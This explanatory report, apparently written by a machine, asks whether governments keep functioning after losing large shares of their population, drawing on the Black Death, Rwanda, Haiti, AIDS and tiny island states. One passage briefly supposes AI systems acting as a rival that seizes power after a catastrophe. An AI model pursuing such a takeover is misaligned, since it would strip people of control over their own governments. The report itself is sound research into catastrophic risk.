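# Could governments keep functioning after losing most of their population? Evidence from history and the bearing on AI catastrophe scenarios

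## What it means for a government to keep functioning

Every government depends on people to pay taxes, staff offices, repair power lines and obey the police. Historians, political scientists, civil-defence planners and researchers of catastrophic risk have studied the separate question of how much a government depends on the size of its population. The answer is relevant to how states should prepare for extreme pandemics and nuclear war, and to what would follow a catastrophe caused by advanced artificial intelligence (AI). This report is about mass mortality, which here means the death of a tenth or more of a population within months or a few years.

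Some governments have survived the loss of roughly half their population. Adam Van Buskirk writes in *Collapse Won’t Reset Society*, a 2022 essay in the magazine Palladium, that the Black Death killed between 30 and 50 percent of the population, yet England's royal courts stopped for only two months. Many people nonetheless assume that the death of half a population would end organised government, and officials have voiced similar fears about pandemics in general. After one pandemic exercise, David Nabarro, then the United Nations coordinator for influenza, thought it quite likely that "by day 28 all systems will have fallen apart", the trade journal Domestic Preparedness reported.

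### State capacity

Political scientists use the term state capacity for a government's ability to carry out its decisions across its territory, including by taxing, administering, judging and enforcing. Much of their work builds on the sociologist Michael Mann's 1984 distinction between despotic and infrastructural power. Despotic power is the range of things rulers can order without negotiating with anyone. Infrastructural power is the ability to put those orders into effect throughout the realm. The Queen of Hearts in *Alice in Wonderland* has the despotic power to order anyone beheaded, but she needs infrastructural power to hunt Alice down. An emergency law passed during a plague adds to a government's despotic power but not to its infrastructural power.

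Hanson and Sigman (2021), in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, define state capacity by four core functions: protecting against outside threats, keeping internal order, providing the basic infrastructure an economy needs, and raising revenue. They identify three abilities behind these functions, which they call extractive (getting revenue), coercive (commanding force) and administrative (running a competent bureaucracy). The three are strongly interrelated in their annual estimates for 1960 to 2015. A state needs tax revenue to pay its soldiers, and it has trouble collecting taxes without soldiers or clerks.

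*State Capacity as Power* (Lindvall and Teorell 2016) defines state capacity more formally, as the strength of the causal link between a policy and the outcome the government wants from it. Governments strengthen that link with resources, chiefly revenue, skilled staff and information about the country. The paper proposes multiplying these resources together, as economists do with labour and capital in a production function, because plenty of one cannot make up for the absence of another. For example, a government with ample revenue will waste it if it doesn't know who lives where.

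Under this formula, the capacity a state retains after a catastrophe depends heavily on how the losses are divided among the three resources, because their scores are multiplied. If a state scores 1 on each resource, on a scale from 0 to 1, its capacity is also 1. A total loss of 0.9 points, spread evenly, lowers each resource to 0.7 and capacity to about 0.34. The same loss to a single resource lowers capacity to 0.1. These figures are invented, and the formula is a proposed measure defended by analogy, not drawn from any study of disasters. Still, it gives a reason to expect that two catastrophes of the same size can leave governments in very different condition.

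Lindvall and Teorell also warn against inferring capacity from results such as high tax compliance, since this reasoning easily becomes circular. They would measure resources instead. This advice is hard to follow for past catastrophes, because much of the evidence historians have is of results, such as court sessions, tax receipts and registers of deaths. This evidence also overrepresents offices that kept working, because those that collapsed left few records.

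### The law, the leaders and the orders

A government can survive a disaster at three levels. The state may survive in law, so that other states still treat it as existing. Its leaders may survive. Officials and citizens may keep carrying out its orders.

A state's legal standing, its leadership and its administration can each survive without the other two. Suppose a disease kills half of the ten million people in Marenia, an invented republic, in one winter. In the first case, the president, the ministers and everyone entitled to succeed them die, and the provincial offices stand empty. Marenia's ambassador still votes at the United Nations and its treaties still bind, but nobody governs the country. In the second case, the cabinet escapes abroad, a neighbour annexes Marenia, and the rest of the world accepts the annexation. The cabinet still meets every week and issues decrees, but nobody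 reads them. In the third case, the cabinet is dead and the world has accepted the annexation, but Marenian tax clerks, constables and water engineers still come to work and apply the old tax code and ration rules because the new rulers have found no reason to stop them.

Berlin in 1945 came fairly close to this last version. Hitler was dead and Germany had surrendered unconditionally, yet after an interruption of some months many low-level officials and essential workers went back to their jobs, according to Van Buskirk's Palladium essay. Pension offices lasted longest. Hitler had signed a decree in 1941 granting payments to foreign volunteers in the Waffen SS, and in 2019 the German government was still paying pensions from that era to people abroad. The essay shows that government offices can keep working after a regime collapses, but its picture of everyday continuity is more an illustration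 than a measurement, because it relies partly on an imagined tram conductor who "likely" missed no more than one tax return.

State capacity describes one of the three levels, the carrying out of orders. Breakdown is the point at which a government can no longer get its orders carried out, even if its leaders are alive. British planners used the word in a similar sense during the Cold War.

Legal survival requires much less than the term suggests. Lawyers usually start from the *Montevideo Convention on the Rights and Duties of States* (1933), a treaty among American states. Article 1 lists four qualifications for statehood: a permanent population, a defined territory, a government, and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. Only a handful of states are parties to the treaty, but *International legal persons* notes that lawyers commonly take the list to reflect customary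 law.

The article requires a population but doesn't specify its size. The International Law Commission (2022), the United Nations body that works on the codification of international law, took the requirement to apply regardless of population size. The American *Restatement of the Law, Third*, an influential summary of foreign relations law, requires a "significant and permanent" population but gives no figure. Nauru, with about 10,000 people, is a member of the United Nations, and the General Assembly has more than once recognised that the Pitcairn Islands, population 54, could in theory claim statehood. The Rule of Law Education Centre, which gives both examples, cautions that a tiny population makes a fully functional government hard to sustain. Scholars who use a population threshold do so for convenience. The Correlates of War Project, a database of states since 1815, uses half a million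 inhabitants as one of its signs of sovereignty.

An older line of thought suggests that a state might lose its legal existence if it stopped meeting the criteria for statehood. Cambridge University Press' *The Making of States* (2024) quotes a 1929 arbitral award that tied statehood to whether the state "actually exercises independent public authority" over its territory. On that view, a breakdown of government would eventually put the state's legal existence in doubt. Governments have recently leaned the other way, prompted by the prospect that rising seas will empty some island states. According to the International Law Commission's *Sea-level rise in relation to international law* (2025), most governments that addressed the question in United Nations debates held that the Montevideo article covers the creation of states, not their continuity or extinction.

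The International Court of Justice similarly said in its advisory opinion on climate change of 23 July 2025 that once a state exists, the disappearance of one of its constituent elements would not necessarily end its statehood. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 July 2025* (2025) singled out this passage as important for small islands. The Court did not list the elements, but a commentary from Columbia Law School finds it difficult to read them as anything other than the four Montevideo criteria, which include population. The statement's legal weight is uncertain. One contributor to Verfassungsblog, a legal commentary site, points out that the Court gave no reasoning for it. Another thinks it could mean simply that statehood is hard to lose or, much more broadly, that statehood could persist with neither people nor land. *State Continuity, Self-Determination and Sea-Level Rise*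 rejects the argument that a state would lose its statehood if its entire population left.

This reasoning concerns islanders who are alive somewhere else, and it may not apply to a country whose people have died. But nothing in it suggests that a state would legally cease to exist if it lost half its people, or even nine tenths. A state's legal existence is therefore almost no evidence that anyone still governs it.

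### Government, civilization and the species

The loss of a government, the collapse of a civilization and the extinction of humanity are different events, though popular accounts of disaster tend to treat them as the same. A government is lost when it breaks down or is replaced. A civilization collapses when the complex society around the government loses its cities, long-distance trade, and specialised occupations and learning. Extinction is the death of every human being.

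Of government collapse, civilizational collapse and human extinction, only extinction entails the other two. A country can lose effective government and keep much of its economy. Even in Somalia, long among the least governed places in the world, people have mobile phone service. A civilization could also collapse and leave millions of survivors under small local rulers. If a catastrophe killed half of the world's roughly eight billion people, four billion would remain. A catastrophe that killed 99 percent would leave almost any modern state in a desperate situation, but about 80 million people would survive, which is still far from extinction.

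Specialists do not always distinguish the terms either. Kemp (2024), in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, writes that collapse is, at heart, the fall of a state. Equating the two is risky because the dataset, which dates the start and end of more than 440 states over some 5,000 years, counts as an ending both the ruin of a state's political, economic and social institutions and a coup that merely put a new dynasty on the Chinese throne. Kemp acknowledges the problem and hopes to separate the two in later versions. Until then, a count of fallen states is a poor guide to how often government as such has failed. Kemp still has good reason to study states, since scholars have few accepted definitions of a "civilization" and it is even harder to say when one began or ended.

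### What a government needs

A government needs staff, revenue, labour, working infrastructure, command over force, and enough consent that it seldom has to use force to get its orders carried out. This list follows the political scientists' own but adds infrastructure, because a modern ministry can do very little without electricity or telephones.

Deaths remove trained officials, whom the state can replace only slowly. Lindvall and Teorell write that strong administrative institutions take time to build up and that money alone does not buy them. Deaths also leave fewer taxpayers and farm workers, and they make the government's records inaccurate, since the tax roll now lists dead people as owners and debtors. Pipes and power stations remain intact, but many of the people who run and repair them are gone. The police and the army shrink too, while the survivors have reasons to wonder whether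 the old rules still hold.

Discussions of disaster usually give too little attention to consent. Lindvall and Teorell treat legitimacy, which they define as an internalised motivation to obey, as separate from capacity, but they grant that the two combine, since the state has less to enforce where people are already inclined to comply. Coercion works only where officials can tell who has obeyed, and a government short of officials often can't. Habit may partly make up for this. Van Buskirk notes in Palladium that Afghan civil servants kept reporting for work without pay for months after the Taliban victory of 2021, and he suggests that most people in such a position have nothing better to do.

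### Why the share killed is a poor measure

Any comparison should start with the share of the population killed, but that share alone is a poor predictor of whether a government survives. The Cuban and Iranian revolutions overturned governments without any great physical disaster, while North Korea lost between 1 and 2 percent of its people to famine after the Soviet collapse and the regime used food to tighten its control. A comparison also needs at least four other variables: how quickly people die, who dies, what is destroyed, and whether a rival for power is present.

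The speed of the losses matters because training replacements takes time. A tax office that loses half its clerks over ten years has to replace a twentieth of its original staff each year, which most offices do anyway. If it loses half in three months, many of the people who would have trained the new clerks will have died.

Who dies matters. If Marenia employed 100,000 officials, a disaster that killed all of them and nobody else would kill 1 percent of the population, well short of mass mortality, but would leave the country without a government. A disease that killed half the population but mostly spared people of working age would be a far worse human calamity, yet might do less harm to the offices. Where the deaths occur matters too, since many states keep their senior officials, records and central bank in one city.

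A war can destroy roads, archives and power lines that an epidemic would leave standing. Berlin's experience after the Second World War suggests that a government's administration can recover from heavy physical damage within a year or two. By the 1946 tax year, revenues there were steady enough for the occupying powers to balance their domestic budgets. But those powers had functioning states behind them, and a catastrophe that struck every country at once would leave no outside state to help restore services.

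The last variable is the presence of a rival for power, an organised body able to take over when a government weakens. The rival is usually an invader or a rebel army, but in some scenarios it could be AI systems. Van Buskirk gives this variable nearly all the weight. He finds it hard to name any death toll that would by itself change how a society is governed, and he observes that it was organised groups with a programme that wiped out old claims, such as pre-1949 debts in China and farm deeds in Cuba.

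The argument is persuasive about who gains from a disaster but weaker as a claim about breakdown. A government can lose the power to collect taxes or keep the water running even when no rival is challenging it, and cases in which up to half the population was lost cannot settle what would happen at 80 or 90 percent. A rival's strength is also not independent of the other four variables, because a rebel army drawn from a dying population loses people too, whereas an invader from an untouched country arrives at full strength.

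## How few people and officials a government can run on

A country with half as many children needs about half as many teachers, but it still needs a finance ministry, a supreme court and the same border posts. These are fixed functions, which need about the same staff whether the population is large or small. When people die in large numbers, the survivors have to fund and staff all of them.

### The arithmetic of fixed functions

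A simple formula gives the yearly cost of government for each person:

cost per head = F/N + v

F is the yearly cost of the fixed functions, N is the number of people, and v is the cost of serving each person, for example with schooling or a pension. As N falls, v stays the same, but each person's share of the fixed cost, F/N, doubles every time the population halves, so it rises slowly at first and very steeply later.

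Marenia, the invented republic of ten million people, had 100,000 officials, 20,000 of them in fixed functions. Its government spent $2,000 per resident each year, a fifth of it on those functions, so F is $4 billion and v is $1,600. The table assumes that officials die at the same rate as everyone else and that the government closes nothing.

| Population lost | Survivors | Cost per head | Officials needed | Officials left |
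|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000,000 | $2,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 50 percent | 5,000,000 | $2,400 | 60,000 | 50,000 |
| 90 percent | 1,000,000 | $5,600 | 28,000 | 10,000 |
| 99 percent | 100,000 | $41,600 | 20,800 | 1,000 |

If Marenia lost half its population, it would need a fifth more officials per person and would be short one in six of the officials it needed. It could probably manage with overtime and some hasty promotions. After a 90 percent loss, it would have about a third of the officials it needed. After a 99 percent loss, it would have one in twenty, and even if it could train replacements, a fifth of all survivors, including children, would have to work for the government.

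If the average Marenian earns $10,000 a year and the government can collect at most 40 percent of that, it can no longer cover its spending once about 83 percent of the population has died. This limit depends heavily on how much of the original spending was fixed. It falls to 67 percent if half the spending was fixed and rises to 95 percent if only a twentieth was.

These figures describe a government that changes nothing, but a real one would close embassies and merge ministries. The other terms would change too. Orphans and invalids would raise v, while empty classrooms would lower it. Income per head could rise if survivors took over the best land, or collapse if trade stopped. The formula is still useful because its shape suggests that losing the second half of a population would harm a government much more than losing the first.

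### Whether small countries have larger governments

If fixed functions are a burden, small countries should spend a larger share of their income on government. *Openness, Country Size and Government* (Alesina and Wacziarg, 1998) reported that countries with smaller populations had higher public consumption, which is what a government spends on running its services, as a share of gross domestic product (GDP). These countries were also more open to trade, which complicates the result because governments in open economies may spend more to cushion their people against shocks from abroad.

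Small countries differ from large ones in many ways besides size, so what looks like an effect of size in a comparison between countries may come from one of those other differences. Ram (2009), in *Openness, country size, and government size*, tried to remove this problem using 41 years of data on more than 150 countries. He found the same pattern as Alesina and Wacziarg when he pooled all the observations, but little evidence of it when he used fixed effects, which in practice compare each country with itself over time. The economist Andrew Musau later reproduced these estimates almost exactly, as Ram (2019) notes in *Reply to “A Replication Study of ‘Openness, Country Size, and Government Size’”*.

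Krieger and Meierrieks (2020), in *Population size and the size of government*, studied 130 countries from 1970 to 2014 and reached the opposite conclusion from Alesina and Wacziarg. They point out that population and government both tended to grow over those decades, and that two series that drift upwards can look related even if neither affects the other. The usual methods, including fixed effects, showed a negative link between population and government size, but the regression errors also drifted, which makes such results unreliable. They then used a model that separates short-run changes from the long-run relationship, estimating it for each country and averaging the results. In one version, a 1 percent larger population led in the long run to a government share about 2.1 percent larger.

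That number is hard to take literally. It implies that if one country's population doubled while other countries' populations stayed the same, the government's share of its economy would more than quadruple. Krieger and Meierrieks also found that the size of the effect varied markedly between four editions of the same economic dataset, although it was positive in all of them.

The dispute weakens the idea of fixed functions less than it first appears to. Krieger and Meierrieks accept that large countries save money by spreading fixed costs, and they cite a study of English local government in which bigger authorities had lower administrative costs. They argue that other costs of size, such as congestion, crime, civil conflict and demands from more interest groups, outweigh the savings. A depopulated country would escape some of those costs. But the average population in their data grew by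 2 percent a year, which gives a government time to adjust. A regression on such data provides very little evidence about a country that loses half its people in a winter.

### Governments of a few thousand people, or a few dozen

The smallest governments in the world provide a more direct test, though all of them have help.

Tuvalu, a Pacific island country with a seat at the United Nations, has about 9,900 people. The IMF's *Tuvalu 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2025) projected that its government would spend 122 percent of GDP in 2025. The government can spend more than the economy produces because most of the money comes from outside it. Grants were projected to bring in 44 percent of GDP and fishing licences 42 percent. Taxes were projected at 17 percent of GDP and the government's wage bill at 36 percent, so taxes would cover less than half of officials' pay.

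Tuvalu has no central bank and uses the Australian dollar. Under a treaty that took effect in August 2024, Australia has committed more than AU$150 million, about 175 percent of Tuvalu's annual GDP, to support including sea defences, an undersea cable, air links and budget aid. The treaty also lets 280 Tuvaluans a year, about 3 percent of the population, move to Australia, and more than 80 percent of the population registered for the first ballot for these places. This migration draws away people who could staff the government, and the IMF already reports labour shortages in the public sector.

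Niue, with about 1,700 people, makes its own laws in free association with New Zealand, and Niueans are New Zealand citizens. Its staff lists show fixed functions staffed at close to their minimum. The Government of Niue's *Fiscal Strategy and National Budget Overview, Financial Year 2025-2026, Book 2* (2025) provides for 22 staff in the office of the prime minister and cabinet, 21 in the legislature, 23 in the public service commission, 10 in the foreign affairs office, and 6 in the government law office, only one of them classed as professional or technical staff. That is 82 people, or about one for every twenty residents, not counting teachers, nurses, police officers or tax collectors. At the same ratio, Marenia would need nearly half a million people in those five offices.

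Yet 82 people are enough to run the centre of a government. F is fixed only if a government keeps doing everything it did before. A small government can do less of each thing and let one person hold several posts.

Government spending per resident is still very high. In its *Fiscal Strategy and National Budget Overview, Financial Year 2026-2027* (2026), the Government of Niue plans to spend NZ$83.4 million, or about NZ$49,000 per resident, and expects revenue of NZ$65.8 million. It expects tax and customs to raise NZ$15.3 million, less than the NZ$21.7 million budgeted for personnel. The broadcaster TV Niue, in *Government prioritizes investments in social and economic infrastructure*, put the cost per head of maintaining Niue's assets, such as roads, pipes and public buildings, at three times New Zealand's.

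New Zealand and other donors fill much of the gap. Donors provide more than a third of Niue's revenue, according to the New Zealand foreign ministry's *Niue Country Plan*. That support can be slow to arrive. Niue's government budgeted for NZ$15.4 million from donor projects in 2025–26 but had recorded only NZ$0.8 million when it published its next budget. New Zealand also lends specialists for short visits as part of a package worth $13 million over five years, according to *NZ to send civil servants to boost Niue's public sector* (2024), a report by the public broadcaster RNZ.

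Niue's 2026 budget names low population as the country's greatest challenge because it limits both the supply of workers and the demand for what they produce. The budget suggests using remote work and AI to cover missing skills. Niue had about 5,200 people in 1966 and has since lost roughly two thirds of them, mostly to New Zealand. Its government kept functioning throughout the decline, and Niue became self-governing in 1974. But the decline took decades, people emigrated rather than died, and New Zealand helped fund the government.

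Pitcairn, a British territory in the South Pacific with a few dozen residents, has an elected council and a mayor, but Britain and New Zealand do most of the governing. Most working adults on the island hold at least one part-time government job. Britain funds nearly all of the budget, its high commissioner to New Zealand also serves as governor, and much of the administration is based in New Zealand. When seven Pitcairn men stood trial for sexual offences in 2004, outsiders had to serve as judges and lawyers and do much of the police work, because an island of about 50 people could not provide an impartial court.

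Montserrat, a British territory in the Caribbean, comes closest to a sudden loss of population. It had about 10,500 people when the Soufrière Hills volcano began erupting in July 1995. The authorities evacuated the capital, Plymouth, for the last time in April 1996. In June 1997 avalanches of hot gas and rock killed 19 people, and later ones buried much of Plymouth. By 1998 about 3,000 people remained, a loss of roughly 70 percent, nearly all of it through emigration.

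The government moved its offices to the north of the island and went on collecting taxes and passing laws. It held an election in November 1996, and for the 2001 election it replaced the old constituencies with a single island-wide one because several were empty. Before the eruption, Montserrat paid its own day-to-day costs. Since then, Britain has paid more than half of them in most years, and the population has recovered only to about 4,400. The formula predicts roughly this level of British support, but the island also lost its port, its airport and more than half of its land, so the loss of taxpayers can't explain all of it.

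Montserrat's officials had advantages they would not have had in a plague. They could hand over their files before they left, and the government could rehire some of them. Britain was already responsible for defence and internal security, a regional court supplied the judges, and a regional central bank issued the currency.

Tuvalu's government could probably last longest of the four without a larger state's support, because its fishing fees come from several countries, but it would still need to use another country's currency. Niue would lose a large part of its budget and its supply of specialists. Montserrat would have to cover costs it has not been able to pay alone for about thirty years, and Pitcairn's formal government would more or less stop. All four would be exposed to a catastrophe that struck Australia, New Zealand and Britain at the same time. Much of their spending goes toward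 maintaining a standard of living that includes airports, hospitals and overseas scholarships, which a poorer government could do without.

### One percent of the United States

After a loss of 99 percent, Marenia would still have ten times as many people as Tuvalu. Numbers alone are clearly not the obstacle.

The early United States is a larger example of a government that ran on few people and officials. One percent of the present US population of about 342 million is 3.4 million, slightly fewer than the 3.9 million people, nearly 700,000 of them enslaved, counted in the first federal census in 1790. The country already had a constitution, a congress, courts and customs houses. In the early 1790s the federal government had fewer than a thousand civilian employees, excluding postmasters. It now has about two million, so if a catastrophe killed 99 percent of the population, including the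 same share of federal employees, about 20,000 employees would survive, far more than the government had under George Washington.

But the 3.4 million survivors would have a much larger country to govern than Americans had in 1790, and far more to maintain. The United States then covered about 865,000 square miles, with between four and five people per square mile. It now has four times the land, so the survivors would number about one per square mile, probably scattered in small groups thousands of miles apart. They would have more than four million miles of public road, or over a mile each, along with more than 90,000 dams and over 90 nuclear reactors, some of which become dangerous if nobody looks after them. Their government would have to repair or abandon bridges and other structures that didn't exist in 1790, and either choice takes people who understand those structures.

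The survivors would have skills suited to the country as it was before the catastrophe. Most American households in 1790 farmed and were used to being governed by a local magistrate, a sheriff and the militia. Fewer than 2 percent of American workers now farm, and a surviving federal employee is more likely to know one part of a benefits system than how to run a county.

Survivors would also inherit advantages that the Americans of 1790 lacked, including warehouses, vehicles, medical knowledge and more housing than they could use. For a few years they could live partly on leftover supplies. They could also reduce F by withdrawing to one region, as Montserrat's government did when it moved north. A United States that governed only the Ohio valley might work quite well with 3.4 million people, but its government would have lost most of the territory it claimed.

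Even the early federal government was less capable than the Constitution suggests. When farmers in western Pennsylvania refused to pay a federal tax on whiskey, President Washington had to call up nearly 13,000 militiamen in 1794 to enforce it. The comparison with 1790 shows that a few million people can support a government, but not that any few million survivors could run the one they inherited.

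### When the trained staff are gone

A disaster can also kill a large share of a government's staff while leaving most of the population alive. The earthquake of 12 January 2010 struck near Haiti's capital, Port-au-Prince, shortly before 5 p.m., when many officials were still at work. It wrecked the presidential palace, the parliament and nearly every ministry. Estimates of the dead run from under 100,000 to more than 300,000, or between 1 and 3 percent of a population of about ten million. Estimates of the share of central-government employees killed are usually between 16 and 20 percent. The civil service's death rate was several times the national rate because so much of the government was concentrated in the capital.

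President René Préval survived and ran what was left of the government from a police station near the airport. Haiti still had its lawful president, so it did not need rules of succession, which can fill a president's office within hours. The government was short of clerks, records and working telephones.

Foreigners did most of the work the government no longer could. The United States took over the airport and sent about 20,000 troops. The earthquake killed the head of the United Nations mission and about a hundred of its staff, but the mission stayed and received reinforcements. Aid agencies supplied most of the shelter and medical care. In April the government set up a recovery commission led by Prime Minister Jean-Max Bellerive and former American president Bill Clinton, with foreign donors among its members.

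Schools in the capital began to reopen in April, and Haiti held its postponed national election in November, with voter rolls that still listed many of the dead. Many ministries stayed in temporary quarters for years. Foreign aid probably slowed the state's recovery. The office of the United Nations special envoy for Haiti calculated in 2011 that only about 1 percent of humanitarian funding had gone to the Haitian government. Foreign organisations could also outbid the government for the remaining trained staff. But charities had provided much of the country's schooling and health care even before the earthquake, so the disaster does not fully explain the government's weakness afterwards.

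Rwanda's courts lost a much larger share of their staff. The genocide of April to July 1994 killed at least half a million people, and by many estimates 800,000, out of about seven million. By commonly cited counts, the number of judges fell from about 750 to 244, and the number of prosecutors from 70 to 12. The others had been killed, had fled the country, or were in prison as suspects. The Rwandan Patriotic Front, the rebel army that ended the genocide, took over the state and staffed many of its offices with returning exiles.

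Rwanda's courts had to restart with far more cases than before. Foreign aid groups helped train new judges and investigators in courses lasting a few months, and foreign lawyers came to defend suspects. Most judges before 1994 had no law degree, so standards fell less than the short training might suggest. The first genocide trials opened in December 1996, about two and a half years after the killing began. By 2001 the courts had tried roughly 6,000 people, while well over 100,000 were still in prison. At that pace the remaining cases would have taken close to a century.

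The government stopped relying on trained staff and adapted *gacaca*, a traditional form of village hearing. In 2001 Rwandans elected about 250,000 lay judges, and these courts handled nearly two million cases before they closed in 2012. Human Rights Watch monitored them for years and criticised them for corruption, for denying lawyers to the accused, and for convicting some people on weak evidence. In 2004, ten years after the genocide, a reform of the ordinary courts replaced the existing judges with a smaller group, mostly law graduates.

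How long it takes to replace judges therefore depends on the qualifications people will accept. Rwanda found basic replacements within about two years but needed about ten to build a properly qualified bench. A government can also fill posts in a tax office or land registry sooner by accepting less qualified staff, but this is much riskier in a power station, where a few trained people keep the plant from failing.

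### The collapse that AIDS did not cause

Around 2000, many officials and researchers feared that AIDS would severely weaken the states of southern Africa. Botswana's president, Festus Mogae, warned in 2000 that his people were "threatened with extinction." At the end of 2001, the United Nations AIDS programme, UNAIDS, estimated that almost 39 percent of Botswana's adults carried HIV.

The reasoning behind the forecasts was plausible. AIDS kills people in their most productive years, so it would take teachers, soldiers, tax officials and nurses faster than governments could train new ones. Revenue would fall while the cost of caring for the sick and the orphaned rose, and weakened armies would leave governments open to coups or invasion. Some evidence seemed to confirm the first step. UNAIDS reported that Zambia had lost 1,300 teachers in the first ten months of 1998, about two thirds of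 the number it trained each year. In 2003 the economists Clive Bell, Shantayanan Devarajan and Hans Gersbach, writing for the World Bank, argued that without a strong response South Africa's economy could collapse within a few generations.

Alex de Waal, a British specialist on African politics, had written some of the warnings himself. In *AIDS and Power: Why There Is No Political Crisis – Yet* (2006), he set out to explain why no government had fallen. AIDS deaths were spread over many years and happened mostly at home, where families bore the burden. In opinion surveys, Africans tended to rank jobs and poverty above AIDS as problems for their governments to solve, so leaders had little to fear from handling the epidemic badly. Activists demanded medicine and rights but did not try to overthrow the existing political order. Foreign donors gave governments money, and sometimes prestige,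 for running AIDS programmes.

Later assessments mostly supported de Waal. The AIDS, Security and Conflict Initiative found little sign that the epidemic had brought down states or started wars, but de Waal helped to lead this research programme, so it was not an independent check on his book. A 2005 review for UNAIDS by Tony Barnett and Gwyn Prins had already found that many widely repeated claims about AIDS and security, including some about infection in armies, rested on very little evidence. The early forecasts also used inflated figures. A 2004 national survey put infection among Botswana's adults at about 25 percent, which was still a catastrophe but much less than the earlier figure of 39 percent.

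The slow pace of the losses helps explain why a government can keep working through them. If a quarter of adults carry a virus that takes about ten years to kill, roughly 2.5 percent of adults die of it each year. A ministry that normally replaces 5 percent of its staff each year would have to recruit 50 percent more people than usual, which is a serious strain but one it can plan for. Long illness makes planning harder because many employees keep their posts while too sick to work.

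Treatment arrived too late to explain why governments kept working in the early years of the AIDS epidemic. Botswana began to offer free antiretroviral drugs in 2002 and South Africa in 2004, but at the end of 2005 only about one in six people in sub-Saharan Africa who needed the drugs was getting them. AIDS deaths in South Africa were then close to their peak, and its government was still working. The World Bank economists had forecast a long decline if the response to the epidemic stayed weak. Treatment later changed the epidemic's course, so nobody can say whether that decline would have happened without it.

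Foreign aid did much less to keep government functioning in Botswana and South Africa, which paid for most of their AIDS programmes themselves, than in poorer countries. By 2004 Malawi's health service was so short of staff that the government and donors, led by Britain, raised health workers' pay by about half and paid for more training. The number of professional health workers grew by roughly half over the next five years. AIDS had worsened the shortage but was not its only cause, since many of the missing nurses had emigrated or left because of low pay.

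## England's government during and after the Black Death

England had about eighteen months to replace the people it lost to the Black Death, while governments facing AIDS had years. The epidemic of plague, a bacterial disease, spread from Asia along the trade routes and reached the Dorset port of Weymouth in June 1348. It spread to London by autumn and across the whole country by the following summer, then died down by December 1349. Plague returned in 1361–62, when it killed around 15 percent of the population, and several more times before 1400.

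### How many people died

England had no census, so historians estimate the deaths from records kept for other purposes. Bishops registered each new parish priest and often noted whether the previous one had died. Royal officials held an inquest after the death of a tenant in chief, someone who held land directly from the king. Landlords' manor courts recorded the deaths of tenants because the heirs usually owed a payment.

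These records give different death rates. Palmer (2000), in *English Law in the Age of the Black Death, 1348-1381*, puts the losses at 40 percent among priests with a permanent post and 27 percent among tenants in chief, the great landholders. Neither group is typical, because priests visited the dying, while great landholders ate well and could leave town. Manor court records are a better guide to deaths among ordinary villagers. At Norton in Hertfordshire, a few pages of the court book list sixteen dead tenants, and Herts Memories' *Norton court book and the Black Death* gives an estimate that at least 35 percent of the manor's population died. But such books seldom mention wives, children or landless labourers, so any estimate for a whole village assumes that they died at about the same rate as tenants.

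Stephen Broadberry, Bruce Campbell and colleagues published the best-known reconstruction of England's population in *British Economic Growth, 1270–1870* (2015). They estimate that it fell from 4.81 million in 1348 to 2.60 million in 1351, a loss of 46 percent. They worked out the trend from the number of tenants on manors with records from several dates, and tied it to the poll tax of 1377. About 1.36 million laypeople aged 14 or over paid that tax, but the rolls leave out children and evaders. If 37 percent of the population were under 14 and one adult in ten escaped the tax, England had about 2.4 million people in 1377. If one adult in four escaped it, the figure is about 2.9 million.

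In *The implementation of national labour legislation in England after the Black Death*, Bailey (2024) estimates a larger initial population, about 5.5 million in the mid-1340s, falling to 2.5 million in the mid-1370s. He thinks the first outbreak killed around half. The Digital Humanities Institute reports recent estimates of 40 to 45 percent, Palmer gave a range of a third to a half, and Ole Benedictow has argued for more than 60 percent. A loss of 40 to 50 percent in the first outbreak is a reasonable reading of these estimates.

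### The courts

Edward III retreated to the country, as other wealthy people did, according to Romney Marsh History's *Black Death*. His judges mostly kept working. England's two main royal courts were Common Pleas, which heard private lawsuits at Westminster, and King's Bench, which travelled and dealt mainly with crime and the king's own interests. Van Buskirk writes in Palladium that both sat through the autumn of 1348, with King's Bench at York. He says that in 1349 King's Bench moved to Lincoln and the courts adjourned only for May and June. Historians usually place the adjournment in Trinity term, which began in mid-June that year, so the courts may have closed a little later than he thinks.

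The King's Bench sittings at York are weaker evidence that courts could work through the plague than the Common Pleas sittings at Westminster. King's Bench was at York in the autumn of 1348, when the plague had barely touched the city, if at all. The north suffered mainly in the summer and autumn of 1349. Common Pleas met at Westminster during the following winter and spring, when, according to the chronicler Robert of Avesbury, Londoners buried more than 200 bodies almost every day in one new cemetery.

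Palmer measured the business of the Court of Common Pleas by counting the sheets of parchment in its rolls, and found a steep fall in 1349. Between 1353 and 1356 the rolls were still less than 60 percent of their 1348 size. Since the population had fallen by nearly half, people were suing about as often per head as before. The rolls returned to their old size by 1365, partly because of new kinds of lawsuit, so a much smaller population was then bringing as much litigation as the population of 1348 had.

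Later governments treated such closures as routine. History of Parliament's *Plague, prorogation and the suspension of the courts in fifteenth-century England* (2020) counts at least ten law terms in that century lost wholly or partly to plague.

### Replacing the dead

The government lost some of its most senior people. John Offord, who as chancellor ran the royal secretariat, died in May 1349, and Edward replaced him with John Thoresby in June. The treasurer, William Edington, stayed in office. W. M. Ormrod, in his 1986 essay on the English government and the Black Death, stressed how well the central administration coped. Bailey, who draws on Ormrod's work, credits Edward with "an exceptionally able group of ministers" and a relatively centralised system of courts and officials. Edward was in his mid-thirties and had a nearly grown heir. Losing both to the plague might have tested the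 government much more severely.

The Church's losses are easier to trace. In the West Riding of Yorkshire, 141 parishes changed priests in 1349, 96 of them because of a death, according to the register. Bishops filled these posts quickly, partly by lowering their standards. The pope allowed the bishop of Norwich to appoint sixty clerks who were only 21, below the normal age for a priest. Henry Knighton, a chronicler at Leicester, complained that men who had lost their wives were crowding into the priesthood and that many could barely read. Rwanda's government also lowered its standards to replace its judges after 1994.

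Landed estates had their own system for replacing landholders who died. When a tenant in chief died, a royal official identified the heir, who paid the king to take over the land. If the heir was a child, the king took the estate's income until the child grew up. A wave of deaths among landholders therefore brought the crown extra money for a while.

### Taxes, Parliament and the war

In the spring of 1348, a few months before the plague arrived, Parliament had granted Edward a direct tax for three years, so collectors were due to gather it throughout the epidemic. Since 1334 every town and village had owed a fixed sum towards this tax, and the national total was about £38,000 a year. Deaths did not reduce what a village owed, although the crown excused some of the worst-hit places.

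A year's direct tax of £38,000 came to about 1.9 pence a person before the plague and about 3.5 pence after it, when the population had nearly halved. Even the higher figure was little more than a carpenter's daily pay before the plague, which was 3 pence by Bailey's figures.

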